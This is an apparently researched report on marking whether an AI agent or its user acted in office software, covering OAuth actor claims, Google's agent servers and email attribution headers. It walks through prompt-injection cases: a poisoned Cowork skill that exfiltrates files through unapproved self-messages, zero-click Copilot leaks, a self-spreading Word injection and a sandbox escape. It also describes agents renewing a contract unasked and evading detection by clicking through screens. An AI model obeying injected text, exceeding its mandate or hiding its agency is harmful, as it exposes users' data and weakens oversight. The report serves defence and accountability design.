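# Provenance tags for AI agents in office software: marking what an agent did and what its user did

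## Why it matters whether an agent or its user acted

Provenance tags are labels that show software and readers when an AI agent, rather than a person, sent an email or shared a file. They are needed because AI in office software has recently begun to take actions. For some years it only produced text, such as a summary or a draft, and a person decided what to do with it. An agent is software driven by an AI model that breaks a request into steps, chooses from the tools available to it, and carries out actions such as sending an email.

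Microsoft 365 Copilot Cowork is an agent of this type. It sends email through Outlook, posts in Teams (Microsoft's chat program), schedules meetings, writes Word and Excel files, and reorganises folders in OneDrive and SharePoint, where customers keep their documents. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions* contrasts it with the older Copilot Chat, which generates output for the user to act on. Cowork may work by itself for minutes or hours. Users can also schedule a prompt, such as a briefing every morning at nine, so that nobody need be at the keyboard when it runs. An artefact is anything an action leaves behind, such as an email, a file, a sharing link, a calendar invitation, a chat message or a code commit.

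Office programs have long sent things with no person present, as when a mail rule forwards invoices or a script posts the sales figures every Friday. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) illustrates how an agent differs. An agent that processes invoices finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it to keep the invoices moving. The vendor and the sum may be within the rules, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked for. An employee would have recognised a new commitment and referred it to a manager, and conventional software would have stopped because the case fell outside its rules. Neither the user's request nor the developer's code determines in advance what an agent will do, so it is useful to know afterwards that an agent acted.

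### What a permission check looks at

Cowork "inherits your permissions", as Microsoft puts it, so it takes every action on the authority of the user's account.

In an ordinary permission check, the mail or file server typically receives a request with a credential, usually a token that the sign-in system issued earlier. The server works out which account the token belongs to, looks up what that account may do with the file or mailbox, and allows or refuses the request. It doesn't check whether a person clicked a button or a model called a tool. If both use the same account, both get the same result, and any email they send has the same name in its "From" line.

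The check is still useful, since an agent cannot open a file that its user could not open. But an account's rights are usually much wider than what its owner does with them in a given week. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026), a guide for administrators, lists what tends to accumulate: stale memberships of Teams groups, SharePoint sites open to the whole organisation, and old files that anyone with the link can read. Most people never look through all of this, but an agent with a search tool can do so quickly. OpenAI warns of this gap, noting that a valid credential may open a system without establishing which actions anyone authorised there. The guide calls for every access request to come with answers to further questions, starting with who or what is acting and on whose behalf.

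Delegation, in the strict sense, means giving an agent authority to act for a person while both identities stay visible. Cowork falls short of this for email recipients. PromptArmor notes that it sends mail under the user's identity, so a colleague sees the user's name. Microsoft lists Cowork creating an artefact in OneDrive on behalf of a user among the typical events in its audit log, but that record is for administrators and investigators and is not attached to the email. Some other agents have their own accounts; Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?* (2026) describes agents with a directory profile and a place in the organisation chart. This suits an agent that runs a shared business process better than a personal assistant whose whole job is to answer its user's mail.

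An organisation that has just lost files needs to know whether an employee or an agent sent them out, even if the user is responsible either way. Microsoft tells people who use Cowork with personal accounts, "You are responsible for actions Copilot takes on your behalf." But if an employee sent the files, investigators will look into the employee's reasons, whereas if an agent did, they have to find the text that steered it before the agent reads it again.

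### Prompt injection

The text an agent reads may come from a stranger, who can plant instructions in it that the agent then follows as if they came from its user. This is called prompt injection, and it works because a language model receives the user's request and the material it has looked up as one sequence of text, with no reliable boundary between instructions to follow and content to read. Microsoft warns Cowork's users that the product may "be deceived by malicious hidden instructions".

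In January 2025 the security firm Aim found that an innocent-looking email could make Microsoft's Copilot search internal files, extract sensitive data and hide where the instructions had come from, without the victim clicking on anything (Fortune, 2025). Cato AI Labs later found three more routes of the same general type, jointly called ReLeak (Fadilpašić, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, 2026). Microsoft closed them between 17 September and 15 November 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), and the researchers knew of no real attacks that had used them.

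These leaks all ended in data exfiltration, meaning that private data was sent to someone who should not have it. Agents make more kinds of harm possible, because an injection that could once only slant a summary can now trigger an action. Microsoft's incident response team describes an example in which a finance agent uses an outside service to check suppliers' bank details. Someone alters the description that the agent reads to learn how to call the service. An analyst then asks a routine question about one supplier, and the agent collects thirty unpaid invoices and sends a summary of them along with its query. Every step would pass a permission check, because the organisation had approved the service, the analyst had the right to read the invoices, and the outgoing connection was on the list of permitted ones.

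### The Copilot Cowork case

PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (May 2026) fully demonstrates the same problem in a product that people were already using in preview. PromptArmor sells AI risk monitoring, so it benefits from alarming findings, but the details are specific enough to evaluate, and another source supports one of them.

Before a sensitive action, such as sending an email or posting in Teams, Cowork shows a preview for the user to approve or cancel. Microsoft's *Application card* for Cowork calls this the product's "primary safety mechanism". PromptArmor found that messages addressed to the user are sent without approval, and that the user has no setting to change this. A month earlier, a customer had complained about the same behaviour on Microsoft's forum. In *Cowork can't send emails?*, VirginiaH1 (2026) wrote that Cowork could send mail only to the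 account's owner, because the approval box never appeared. Cowork's output included the explanation that self-sends "appear to be auto-approved". A model's guess about its own platform is weak evidence, but the behaviour in the complaint is consistent with it.

The exemption is unsafe when a message to oneself can load content from outside. Messages in Teams and Outlook may contain images stored on someone else's server. When the user opens the message, the program requests each image, and whoever runs that server receives the request, including any text in the image's address. Cowork can also obtain download links that need no login for files its user can access, and anyone with such a link can fetch the file.

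PromptArmor combined these pieces in an attack that used a skill, a text file that teaches Cowork how to do a type of task. People write skills themselves or download them, and Cowork automatically loads them from a folder in the user's OneDrive. Microsoft does not validate them. In the test file, five of the 81 lines were the injection. When the user asked for a recap of the week's work, Cowork used the skill. It then gathered links that opened recent documents without a login, and sent the user a Teams message with images whose addresses contained those links. No approval box appeared. When the user opened the message, the links went to the attacker's server, and the attacker could download the files, which in the demonstration held financial and personal data. Cowork's display of completed steps showed that it had posted something, but not the text of the message. A web page or a connected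 tool could also supply the injected instructions.

The attack succeeded in all five of PromptArmor's trials. PromptArmor first used the "Auto" setting, which switches between two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It then selected Opus 4.7 alone, the more advanced of the two, and the same injection worked. Opus 4.7 leaked more because it searched more thoroughly and added every document from that week's earlier Cowork sessions. The wording of the user's request made no difference as long as Cowork used the skill.

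Five trials are too few to establish the attack's success rate precisely. An attack that works 60 per cent of the time would succeed five times in a row in about one series out of thirteen, and PromptArmor does not say how the trials were split between the two settings. The exact rate matters less for this attack because a weekly recap is the sort of job people schedule, so a poisoned skill would get a new attempt every week. The parts that Microsoft's software contributed, the unapproved message and the outside images, also do not vary between attempts. In *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a short comment on the finding dated 26 May, Willison (2026) called this type of leak the biggest continuing challenge in designing agents.

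The user was permitted to read those files, create links to them, and write to their own inbox, so no permissions were violated. The exemption for such messages rests on the assumption that sender and recipient are the same person, but here the sender was software following a stranger's text. If the message had carried a mark showing that an agent sent it, Teams could, for instance, have held back the images. *When Your AI Assistant Follows the Wrong Instructions* (Heil, 2026) summarises a red-team talk about an attack that relied on a similar assumption. Cowork wrote private data into its user's own OneDrive, which counted as safe, and an attacker with access to that OneDrive collected it.

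Without such a mark, the available remedies restrict the user as well as the agent. PromptArmor suggests that administrators block downloads from sensitive SharePoint sites, which eliminates the login-free links. The block also limits employees to browser access, so they can no longer download, print or sync those files, or open them in Word or Excel.

Microsoft appears not to have replied publicly to this finding, perhaps partly because PromptArmor presented it as a risk in the design and not as a specific bug. The one documented response concerns a different flaw, which let malicious code escape the closed environment where Cowork runs programs. PromptArmor describes that flaw in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox*. It reported the flaw on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had dealt with it.

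It is harder to establish whether the self-send exemption still exists. According to Microsoft's April instructions, Cowork asked permission before "sending an email or posting a message in Teams", with no mention of an exception. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork overview* (2026), dated 8 September, makes a broader claim: "You approve each action before it happens." A newer control, described in KBY Technologies' *MC1583195*, lets administrators require approval for every email that Cowork sends outside the organisation, or block such email altogether. It does not affect messages to oneself, which never leave the organisation. For government customers, Microsoft requires explicit approval for every action, but the exemption may well remain for everyone else. The documentation already omitted it in April, when users were encountering it, so its absence from later pages is weak evidence that it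 was removed, and nobody seems to have published a retest.

### The provenance tag and four questions

That Teams message lacked a provenance tag, a machine-readable mark on an action or artefact showing that an agent, not a person, produced it, and for whom. The responsible person is the person or organisation that the agent acts for and that answers for it. Simple versions of the tag already exist, including one in the activity log that the code-hosting service GitHub keeps for its business customers. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes a field in that log named "actor_is_agent", which is set to true whenever an AI agent performed the logged action, alongside an identifier for the agent's session. A tag on an email or a file would hold much the same information, but the recipient's software could read it.

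Somebody who receives an artefact may want to know who acted, for whom, who wrote the content, and what untrusted material influenced it. The answers can differ within a single message, though people tend to group the questions together as "made by AI".

| Situation | Who acted | For whom | Who wrote the content | Untrusted influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A manager dictates an email word for word and an agent sends it | The agent | The manager | The manager | None |
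| A manager asks a chatbot for a draft, pastes it into Outlook and presses "Send" | The manager | The manager | An AI model | Whatever the chatbot had read |
| Cowork posts the poisoned weekly recap | Cowork | The user | An AI model, partly on an attacker's instructions | The skill file |

A case from July 2026 shows why the last column is the hardest to fill in. *Context Collapse, Part 3* (Håkon Måløy, En Klype Salt, 2026) describes hidden instructions in a Word document that make Copilot alter a report it is helping to write. Copilot also copies the instructions into the finished file, from which they can spread to the next one. Microsoft had issued two fixes by then, but neither closed the underlying flaw, according to *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026). A tag could correctly record that Copilot edited the report for a named employee,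 but it would not show the reader that the figures were wrong. Similarly, an accurate Cowork recap and a poisoned one would carry identical tags. Tags do make it possible to apply a rule to everything an agent sends, whether or not anyone has tampered with the agent.

The following sections are mainly about who acted and for whom. Software can record both when it carries out an action, provided it can tell the agent's requests from the user's. Authorship becomes unclear as soon as a person rewrites a sentence of the draft. Tracking influence requires a different tool, a taint label, which marks data as coming from, or affected by, an untrusted source. The label has to stay attached while a model reads, mixes and rewrites that data.

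## How software tells an agent's action from its user's

A request to a mail server comes with a credential, a network address and usually an identifier for the program making the request. The server has no other information for telling an agent's action from its user's, so whether it can attach a correct provenance tag depends largely on how the agent signed in.

In ordinary office programs, the distinction between the software's actions and the user's hardly mattered, because the person who clicked "Send" was usually the person whose account the program used. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that an agent splits these roles. The user who asked for the task, the model that chose the action, the program that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate parties. Developers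 can connect them in several ways, some of which leave no trace of the agent.

### Working inside the user's session

When someone signs in to webmail, the server gives the browser a cookie, a string that the browser returns with every later request so that the user need not sign in again. An agent can work in that same browser, for example as an extension or as a program that moves the mouse. Its requests include the user's cookie, so the server receives what it would have received if the user had clicked. The activity log shows the user's account, browser and network address. The log also shows the user's account if the agent signs in with a password that the user pasted into its settings. If the agent's browser runs in a vendor's data centre, the unfamiliar network address may give an investigator a clue, but employees who travel or use a VPN also connect from unfamiliar addresses.

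Agents "often act indistinguishably from users", which leaves gaps in accountability, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used sign-in standard. The paper calls for delegation to replace this impersonation, so that an agent has to prove what its user allowed it to do.

The paper also explains why a conventional log entry is weaker evidence of a user's intent once agents are involved. In a conventional program, a click on a button is a clear and auditable sign of what the user wanted. An agent may start from a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice with a spoken instruction, and has to work out how far its authority goes. An entry showing that Maria shared a file used to be good evidence that she meant to share it. If an agent was using her session, the entry is evidence at most that she asked for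 something.

### Delegated tokens and the "act" claim

Agents that connect to office software from outside generally use OAuth, the standard behind the page where you allow an app to read and send your mail. The agent's program sends the user to the sign-in system, where the user signs in and agrees to a list of permissions, called scopes. The sign-in system then issues an access token, which the program attaches to each request. The agent never receives the user's password, and the user can later withdraw the permission without changing that password. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, can connect to Gmail this way. It became able to draft and send its users' email there in August 2026, as reported in TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'*.

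The server can tell from such a token whose account the request concerns and which registered program sent it, and it can log both. This is a big improvement on a borrowed session, but identifying the program does not always show whether an agent acted. For example, a mail app might have both a "Send" button and an assistant that sends messages by itself. If both use the same registration, their log entries look alike.

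A registration may also reveal little about who is behind it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the leading standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, originally had no authentication. Its developers later adopted a method that lets any program register itself and receive credentials. South calls this a critical security flaw because it produces large numbers of anonymous clients. If one of them appears in a log, an investigator can't tell from its identifier which developer to contact.

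A more exact record needs a token with separate places for the user and the agent. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, defined one in 2020 in RFC 8693, the standard for OAuth token exchange. The agent's program sends the sign-in system two tokens, one representing the user and one proving the agent's own identity. The sign-in system checks both and decides whether this agent may act for this user. If so, it issues a new token for the service that the agent wants to reach. Decoded and shortened, the new token might look like this:

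```
{
  "aud": "https://mail.example.com",
  "scope": "mail.send",
  "sub": "maria@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "assistant-42@agents.example.com"
  }
}
```

The "aud" (audience) claim identifies the one service that should accept the token, and "scope" limits the token to sending mail. The outer "sub" (subject) is Maria, whose permissions apply. The "act" (actor) claim holds the agent's identifier. The mail server can check Maria's rights as before and then write both identifiers into its log. Sign-in systems normally sign such tokens, so an agent that deleted the "act" claim would invalidate the signature.

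RFC 8693 also allows impersonation, in which the sign-in system issues a token without an "act" claim and the mail server can't tell the agent from Maria. Organisations that adopt token exchange therefore get separate identities in their logs only if someone configures the sign-in system to include the actor and the mail server to record it.

The "act" claim can also describe a chain of agents. Suppose Maria's assistant passes a job to a second agent that specialises in scheduling. The scheduling agent's identifier goes into "act", and the assistant's goes into another "act" nested inside it. When the server decides whether to allow the request, it considers only Maria and the scheduling agent. The nested identifier is purely informational. Surapani and colleagues would also want to know which organisation configured the agent, chose its tools and gave it credentials. The "act" claim has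 no separate field for that organisation, although the form of the agent's identifier may reveal it.

The actor claim in RFC 8693 doesn't show whether the actor is an AI. The RFC's example has an administrator acting for a user, and the claim could also describe a human secretary. To use it as a provenance tag, the server needs either another field that marks the actor as an AI or a list of which identifiers belong to agents.

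An agent's identity can also be lost in the last step. Agents often reach a mail or file service through an intermediate MCP server. South notes that MCP does not yet fully standardise how that server signs in to the service behind it, so developers often build their own method. Even if the agent identifies itself correctly to the intermediate server, that server may call the mail service with an ordinary token for Maria's account. The mail service's log would then show Maria and the intermediate server, but not the agent.

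### Agents with their own accounts

An organisation can also give an agent its own account. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID registers each agent in the directory where customers keep their employees' accounts, under a separate identity type. An agent that needs a mailbox or a place in Teams can also have a user account tied to that identity. Administrators can name a human sponsor who is accountable for the agent. Google Cloud also gives each agent that customers run on its platform its own identity, so the agent doesn't need to share a credential with other programs.

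When an agent sends mail from its own account, the mail server checks the agent's own permissions. The log entry has the agent's identifier where an employee's would normally be, so investigators can tell who acted without having to interpret anything. Recipients can also see the agent's name in the "From" line, since the mail comes from the agent's mailbox.

An entry with only the agent's name doesn't always show whom the agent was acting for. If ten people in a finance department can give the same agent tasks, the entry does not show which of them asked for a payment reminder. The agent's sponsor is responsible for it in general but may not know about that email. South found no popular protocol that supports an agent shared by several people with different permissions. The same agent may also work independently at night and on a user's behalf during the day, so one fixed label on its account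 would be wrong for some of its actions. Entra Agent ID handles this by also letting an agent obtain a delegated token for a signed-in user, which makes both identities available for the log.

Giving an agent its own account does not help distinguish its actions from a user's if the agent uses the account to impersonate that user. Google's service accounts, which are accounts for programs, allow this. An administrator can grant one "domain-wide delegation", which lets it act as employees throughout the organisation, within set scopes. The program signs in with its own key and then requests a token in an employee's name. Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server* describes this as "user impersonation".

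When one company makes both the agent and the office software, it hardly needs these methods to recognise the agent's requests. Microsoft and GitHub already record agents' actions in their audit logs, so the missing mark on the Teams message in PromptArmor's attack looks like a design choice. A platform does have trouble recognising outside agents, and Google has recently made rules for those.

### Google's separate entrance for agents

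On 24 November 2026 Google released MCP servers built specifically for agents, covering Gmail, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides, Calendar, Chat and Tasks. It also released a command-line tool for agents running in a programmer's terminal. Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) contrasts both with its older programming interfaces, designed for apps that make predictable calls. Google also added a Workspace AI Tools Addendum to its terms for developers. From 1 February 2027, agents will have to use the new servers or the command-line tool.

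The rule covers any tool that "is or is driven by an AI Agent" (quoted in Smith, 2026, *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers*). It also covers an "AI Harness" (roughly, the program that carries out a model's tool calls) and tools that an AI model drives in some other way. This is much wider than the usual meaning of "agent". Smith thinks it plausibly includes a hobbyist's script that feeds an inbox to a language model, even if the script only prints a summary.

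A nightly backup or a script that follows fixed rules may keep using the old interfaces, since Google says such programs are "not affected by this change". Google therefore separates software with AI from software without it. A script that emails the sales figures every Friday is not marked, although no person sends that email either. This distinction is still sensible because fixed scripts are not open to prompt injection.

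#### How an agent gets its mark

Google relies on developers to declare their agents. A developer registers the agent's program as an OAuth client and selects a box labelled "Use this client for an AI-powered agent". If the box is not selected, Google rejects any request the program makes to the agent servers with a user's delegated token. A developer whose program also has ordinary features has to create a separate client for the agent. A mail app with both a "Send" button and an assistant would therefore have two identifiers, which would distinguish the assistant's log entries from the user's.

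In Apps Script, Google's tool for writing small programs inside Workspace, the default client cannot have the mark, so the author of a script that calls the agent servers has to create a client that can. Service accounts with domain-wide delegation are an exception. They have no box to select for the mark, and Google lets them use the agent servers without it, subject to the administrator's settings. Google can still tell that their requests came through the agent servers.

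When the developer selects the box, the mark is a self-declared tag, which relies only on the word of the agent's developer or operator. Google can then apply the mark to every request from that client, and nothing the model writes can remove it. From that point, it works much like a platform-set tag, which the host software writes outside the AI model's control.

The mark is useful against prompt injection because it depends on a setting in the developer's Google account. Hidden instructions like those in the Cowork attack cannot change that setting, so a hijacked agent would still be marked. The mark does not protect against a developer who never declared the agent.

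#### Undeclared agents

Google forbids developers to disguise an agent to avoid the classification. Smith reports that if they do, or if an agent bypasses the new servers, Google may restrict or remove the tool's access or suspend the developer's account. Google's setup guides describe no test for detecting undeclared agents. Such a test would be hard to build because a request to send an email looks the same whether a fixed script or a model produced it. Only a pattern across many requests, such as searches worded differently every time, might reveal the agent.

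Agents that keep using the old interfaces also face a technical penalty. In *Google Moves Workspace Agents to MCP on Feb 1* (2026), the developer gabrielanhaia quotes Google's announcement that "technical enforcement begins" on 1 February. This seems to mean lower usage limits, not a complete block. In *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Own Servers to Reach Gmail* (2026), Faisal first describes direct access as "being shut off for agents", but then says agents on the old interfaces will be held to the lowest usage tier, whatever plan they are on. Smith likewise writes that the old interfaces will keep working for agents, "slowly and in breach of the terms".

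The lower limits will probably affect few small agents. When Google introduced the tiers in May 2026, it expected fewer than 1 per cent of active developers to need more than the standard tier. That forecast covered developers of every kind, and agents may well make more calls than the average app, but a personal assistant that sends thirty emails a day is unlikely to come near the standard tier's limit.

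Developers therefore have more reason to declare their agents on the new servers than on the old interfaces. The new servers require a declaration for access, so nearly every agent there should have a mark. On the old interfaces, a declaration brings no benefit and may make the developer lose a higher quota. An unmarked request there could come from a calendar app or an undeclared agent. The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reports that the rule has already provoked a backlash among developers and business customers, so some developers may be tempted not to declare their agents.

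#### Sending mail, and asking first

Google's guide to the public Gmail server, as it stood on 4 December, lists tools for sending, replying, forwarding and updating a draft. For a few days, it had seemed that most declared agents would be unable to send email. On 26 November, Smith reported that the server could search mail and create drafts, but that Google reserved sending, replying, forwarding and editing drafts for selected partners. A day later, Kowalski (2026), in *Google documents seven new Gmail MCP operations*, reported that sending, replying and forwarding had been added.

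The same list includes a tool that creates mail filters. A filter keeps sorting messages long after the agent has finished, without a request from any agent. Administrators could trace its later effects to the agent only if somebody had recorded who created the filter.

Google's server requires a person's approval before sensitive actions, such as sending an email, changing a shared calendar event, updating or deleting a file, and accessing shared data. When the agent calls the tool for sending an email, for example, the server returns a form instead of sending the message. The program running the agent shows the form to the user, and the server sends the message only after the user accepts. Google provides a second address with fewer tools for programs that cannot display these forms. Users and administrators can adjust the policy, but a user's approval never overrides an administrator's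 block. An integration that runs unattended can perform only actions that need no approval.

Cowork's approval box is part of the agent product, whereas Google puts the check in the server that sends the message, so it applies to agents from any developer. Google's guide doesn't mention an exemption like Cowork's for messages to oneself, but Microsoft's documentation didn't mention Cowork's exemption either. A weakness of Google's approach is that the agent's own program displays the form and returns the answer, so the server can't verify that a person was asked. A dishonest developer could write a program that always accepts.

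The log is more promising here than with a borrowed session or an ordinary token, because the agent has its own client and entries for that client concern the agent alone. Google lists audit logging and "agent attribution" among the controls for administrators, who can also look up sign-in events when a connection fails. The separate client changes what Google knows about a request, but the agent still inherits its user's permissions.

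### Agents that click through a screen

An agent can avoid all this without anyone making a false declaration. It opens Gmail in a browser where the user is already signed in, clicks "Compose", types the message and clicks "Send". Google's addendum is part of the terms for its programming interfaces, and an agent that works through the web page does not call those interfaces itself. It is unclear whether Google would still regard this as a breach. South warns that such agents bypass all the traditional controls on programming interfaces. Stricter rules for those interfaces may lead some developers to use the browser instead.

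An agent that works through the screen typically sends a screenshot to a model, which chooses a point to click. A program then produces a click there, and the cycle repeats with a new screenshot. A real click travels from the mouse to the operating system, then to the browser, then to the code of the webmail page, which sends a request to the mail server. The server receives only that request, not the click. An agent can insert its click at any stage before the request is sent. Later stages treat it much like a real click unless an earlier stage passes on a marker showing that a program produced it.

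Browsers and operating systems provide a few such warnings:

| Where the agent inserts the click | What can reveal it | What the web page can detect |
|---|---|---|
| In the page, through a script | The browser sets the event's "isTrusted" flag to false | The flag, if the page's code checks it |
| In the browser, through its automation or debugging tools | The browser may set a property called "navigator.webdriver" to true | That property at most, since "isTrusted" is true |
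| In the operating system | Windows adds an "injected" flag, which other programs on the computer can read | Nothing |
| Below the operating system, for example through a virtual machine's mouse | Nothing inside that machine | Nothing |

The "isTrusted" flag distinguishes events that the browser generated from events that a script created. It was never a test for whether a person acted. A value of false is fairly good evidence that software was at work. But if an agent uses Chrome's debugging tools to click, the browser itself generates the event and the flag is true, so a value of true proves almost nothing about who acted.

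"navigator.webdriver" also depends on cooperation. Browsers set it when they start in automated testing mode, and whoever starts the browser can usually suppress it. It normally stays off when an agent runs as an extension in someone's everyday browser. The Windows flag is harder for an ordinary program to avoid, but only software on the user's computer can read it. A mail company would need its own software installed there, and many people would object to a webmail provider that watched their keyboard.

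Websites can also study how the pointer moves and how long the pauses between keystrokes last. An agent that jumps straight to the centre of every button is easy to spot, but its developer can add small irregularities to its movements. This analysis gives only a probability, which may be good enough for showing a puzzle to a suspected bot but is poor evidence in an investigation into who leaked a file.

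Even perfect detection of synthetic input would not identify agents, because other software produces it too. Password managers fill in forms, and people who cannot use a mouse control their computers by voice or with an eye tracker. Software produces the input in these cases, but a person chose the action and meant it to happen at that moment. A tag based on synthetic input alone would label some disabled users' email as the work of an AI.

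The company that runs an agent can tell which clicks the agent made, because its own program made them. Some companies have begun to share this information. In 2025, for example, OpenAI had its ChatGPT agent sign its web requests, so that a website could check the signature against a key that OpenAI publishes. A proposed standard, Web Bot Auth, would make the method general. The method works best when the agent's browser runs on the company's servers and only the agent uses it. When a person and an agent share a browser, only the agent's requests should be signed. The browser's maker is well placed to do this if the agent is built in, because the browser can distinguish the agent's clicks from those made with the mouse.

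## Tagging email sent by an agent

A mail server that recognises an agent's request can record this in its own log, but the recipient's server usually belongs to another organisation and cannot read that log. The information therefore has to travel with the message. It can go in the header, the block of lines such as "From", "To" and "Subject" at the start of every email. Programs can add further lines, known as header fields, which most people never look at.

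Some agents already identify themselves in the text of their emails. Kgomo's *When the Senders Are Machines* describes an email of 8 September 2026 from "Christopher", an agent on the iLands platform. The email criticised the marketing of Kgomo's publishing tool, offered a paid memo on the subject, and ended with a line disclosing that an AI agent had sent it. A person can understand that line, but a mail filter would have to recognise every wording a developer might choose. Kgomo also couldn't tell whether a person had decided to make contact, or who would take responsibility for the exchange.

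### From, Sender and Auto-Submitted

The "From" field holds the author's address, and "Sender" holds the address of whoever sent the message for the author. When a secretary sends a manager's letter, the manager belongs in "From" and the secretary in "Sender". If one person does both, mail programs leave "Sender" out. The email standard of 1982 already allowed for software in this role, since it described the sender as a "person, system or process". An assistant with its own address could therefore send mail like this:

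```
From: Alice <alice@example.com>
Sender: Alice's assistant <assistant@example.com>
```

In August 2025 a few people discussed tagging email sent by agents on an IETF mailing list about structured email, which is email that programs can read as data. In *Structured Email and AI Agents*, Sobieski (2025) had suggested new fields such as "From-Agent" and "To-Agent", so that one person's assistant could write to another's. Richardson (2025), who had himself suggested a field for mail that an agent created, liked the idea. Levine (2025) was sceptical and thought special marks for handling such mail amounted to "just ordinary mail sorting".

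Richardson agreed that the "Sender" field could work, but pointed out that it must contain an email address. If other software began to validate that address, people could no longer put whatever they needed there. Levine replied that he had not seen anyone use "Sender" for validation. Some people had proposed that DMARC, the standard that checks whether a message may use its "From" domain, take "Sender" into account, but he doubted this would happen.

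An address in "Sender" doesn't show whether it belongs to software or a human secretary, which is the real weakness Richardson's joke points to. Mailing lists and newsletter services also put their own addresses there. An assistant that works in its user's mailbox, as Cowork does, has no separate address to enter. Recipients also may not see the field. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) notes that mail programs treat it inconsistently, and gives this as a reason for leaving it out of DMARC. If DMARC checked the field, an attacker could forge a "Sender" that passed while the recipient saw only a false "From".

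A third field, "Auto-Submitted", comes closer to marking email as sent by software. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), a standard known as RFC 3834, defined it mainly to stop automatic programs from answering each other, since two people's automatic holiday replies could otherwise go back and forth indefinitely. Programs mark their replies "auto-replied" and use "auto-generated" for messages that aren't replies, such as the output of a nightly script. Moore's model holiday responder ignores any message that contains the field.

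An agent that emails a briefing every morning could use "auto-generated", and one that answers customers' questions could use "auto-replied". It's less clear what to do if Alice tells her assistant to email Bob about a late delivery. She didn't submit the message by hand, but she asked for it, which isn't much like the periodic process Moore had in mind. If the message carried the field and Bob were away, his autoresponder wouldn't reply, and neither Alice nor her agent would find out that he was on holiday.

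The "Auto-Submitted" field puts an AI agent's email in the same category as an out-of-office reply, and it defines no way to name the responsible person. Moore allowed optional parameters after the keyword, which existing software must tolerate but may ignore. The IETF could have used one to name the responsible person, but the field would still have discouraged automatic replies to the agent's email. The field also does nothing to prevent forgery.

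### How a domain vouches for a message

The basic email protocol lets a sender write any address in "From" and any content in the other fields. Three later standards make some of this checkable. SPF lets the owner of a domain, such as example.com, list the network addresses that may send its mail. SPF doesn't protect header fields, so a tag needs the second standard, DKIM, which adds a cryptographic signature. A shortened header might look like this, with "Agent-of" as the tag:

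```
From: Alice <alice@example.com>
To: Bob <bob@customer.example>
Subject: Revised delivery date
Agent-of: alice@example.com
DKIM-Signature: d=example.com; s=mail1;
  h=from:to:subject:agent-of; bh=...; b=...
```

Alice's mail server first computes a hash of the message text, a short string that changes if the text does, and stores it under "bh". It lists the header fields that the signature will cover under "h". It then signs those fields together with the hash, using a private key that belongs to example.com, and puts the signature under "b". Bob's server reads the domain from "d" and the name of the key from "s", and fetches the matching public key from the DNS, the internet's directory of domain names. If the signature is valid, somebody with example.com's key signed this text and these fields, and nobody has since changed them in any way that matters.

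The sender can list any field under "h", including one it has made up, so a new tag requires no change to DKIM. For example, Levine's message about "Sender" contained the field "Cleverness: minimal", and both of the message's DKIM signatures covered it. But if the sender leaves the tag off the list, any server that handles the message can edit or delete the tag without breaking the signature.

DKIM alone doesn't stop a spammer from signing with their own domain and writing Alice's address in "From". The third standard, DMARC, is designed to catch this. The receiving server looks for a successful SPF or DKIM check for a domain that matches the one in "From". The two domains must be identical under strict alignment, but under relaxed alignment they need only share an organisational domain, roughly the name the organisation registered, so mail.example.com matches example.com. The domain's owner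 also publishes a policy for messages that fail, asking receivers to do nothing special, treat the message as suspicious, or reject it.

The IETF published the current version of DMARC, RFC 9989, on 20 May 2026 and moved the protocol onto its standards track (*IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification*, 2026). A message can pass DMARC through SPF alone, so it can count as authenticated even when no valid signature covers its tag.

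### The agent attribution draft

In *Agent Attribution Header Fields* (2026), Chuang and Gustafsson of Google propose two email header fields for agents. They want recipients to know when an agent has written to them and which people are responsible for it, so that recipients can ask a person to stop unwanted mail.

The first field, "Agent-of", marks the message as coming from an agent and holds the email addresses of the responsible people. If a team shares an agent, the field can list every member or give one address that reaches everyone. It covers two of the four questions about an artefact: whether an agent acted, and for whom. It has no place for the agent's name, its developer or the session in which it acted, whereas the actor claim in an OAuth token can hold the agent's identifier. If Bob wants to report a malfunction, he can write to Alice, but he may not be able to tell which of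 her three assistants wrote to him.

#### More complicated responsibility

The second field, "Agent-attribution", is for more complicated arrangements. It might record that one company owns an agent, a contractor runs it, and Alice gave the instruction. The information is in JSON, a common format for structured data, and the sender converts it into a string of plain characters. Anyone who receives the message can read the contents, because this conversion is not encryption.

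Chuang and Gustafsson have not yet defined names for the relationships, but they expect a public registry to follow. Until it exists, one developer may write "owner" where another writes "operator", and a receiver can be sure of little more than that the sender declared an agent. If a message has both fields, the receiver should combine the lists of people named in them.

An agent may also create other agents. If Alice's assistant starts a scheduling agent, the draft recommends that the assistant pass on her details so that the scheduling agent's mail also names her. The draft doesn't define a method for this handover, which takes place before there is any email. "Agent-of" also doesn't preserve the chain of agents, so mail from the assistant and mail from the scheduling agent would have identical tags.

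#### What the receiver must check

Senders should sign the new fields with DKIM. Receivers that use the fields must confirm that the signature is valid and covers them. A receiver that relies on the responsible person's address must also check that the address's domain is in relaxed alignment with the domain that signed the message. Chuang and Gustafsson borrow alignment from DMARC, which compares the signing domain with the address in "From", and apply it to the addresses of the people in "Agent-of".

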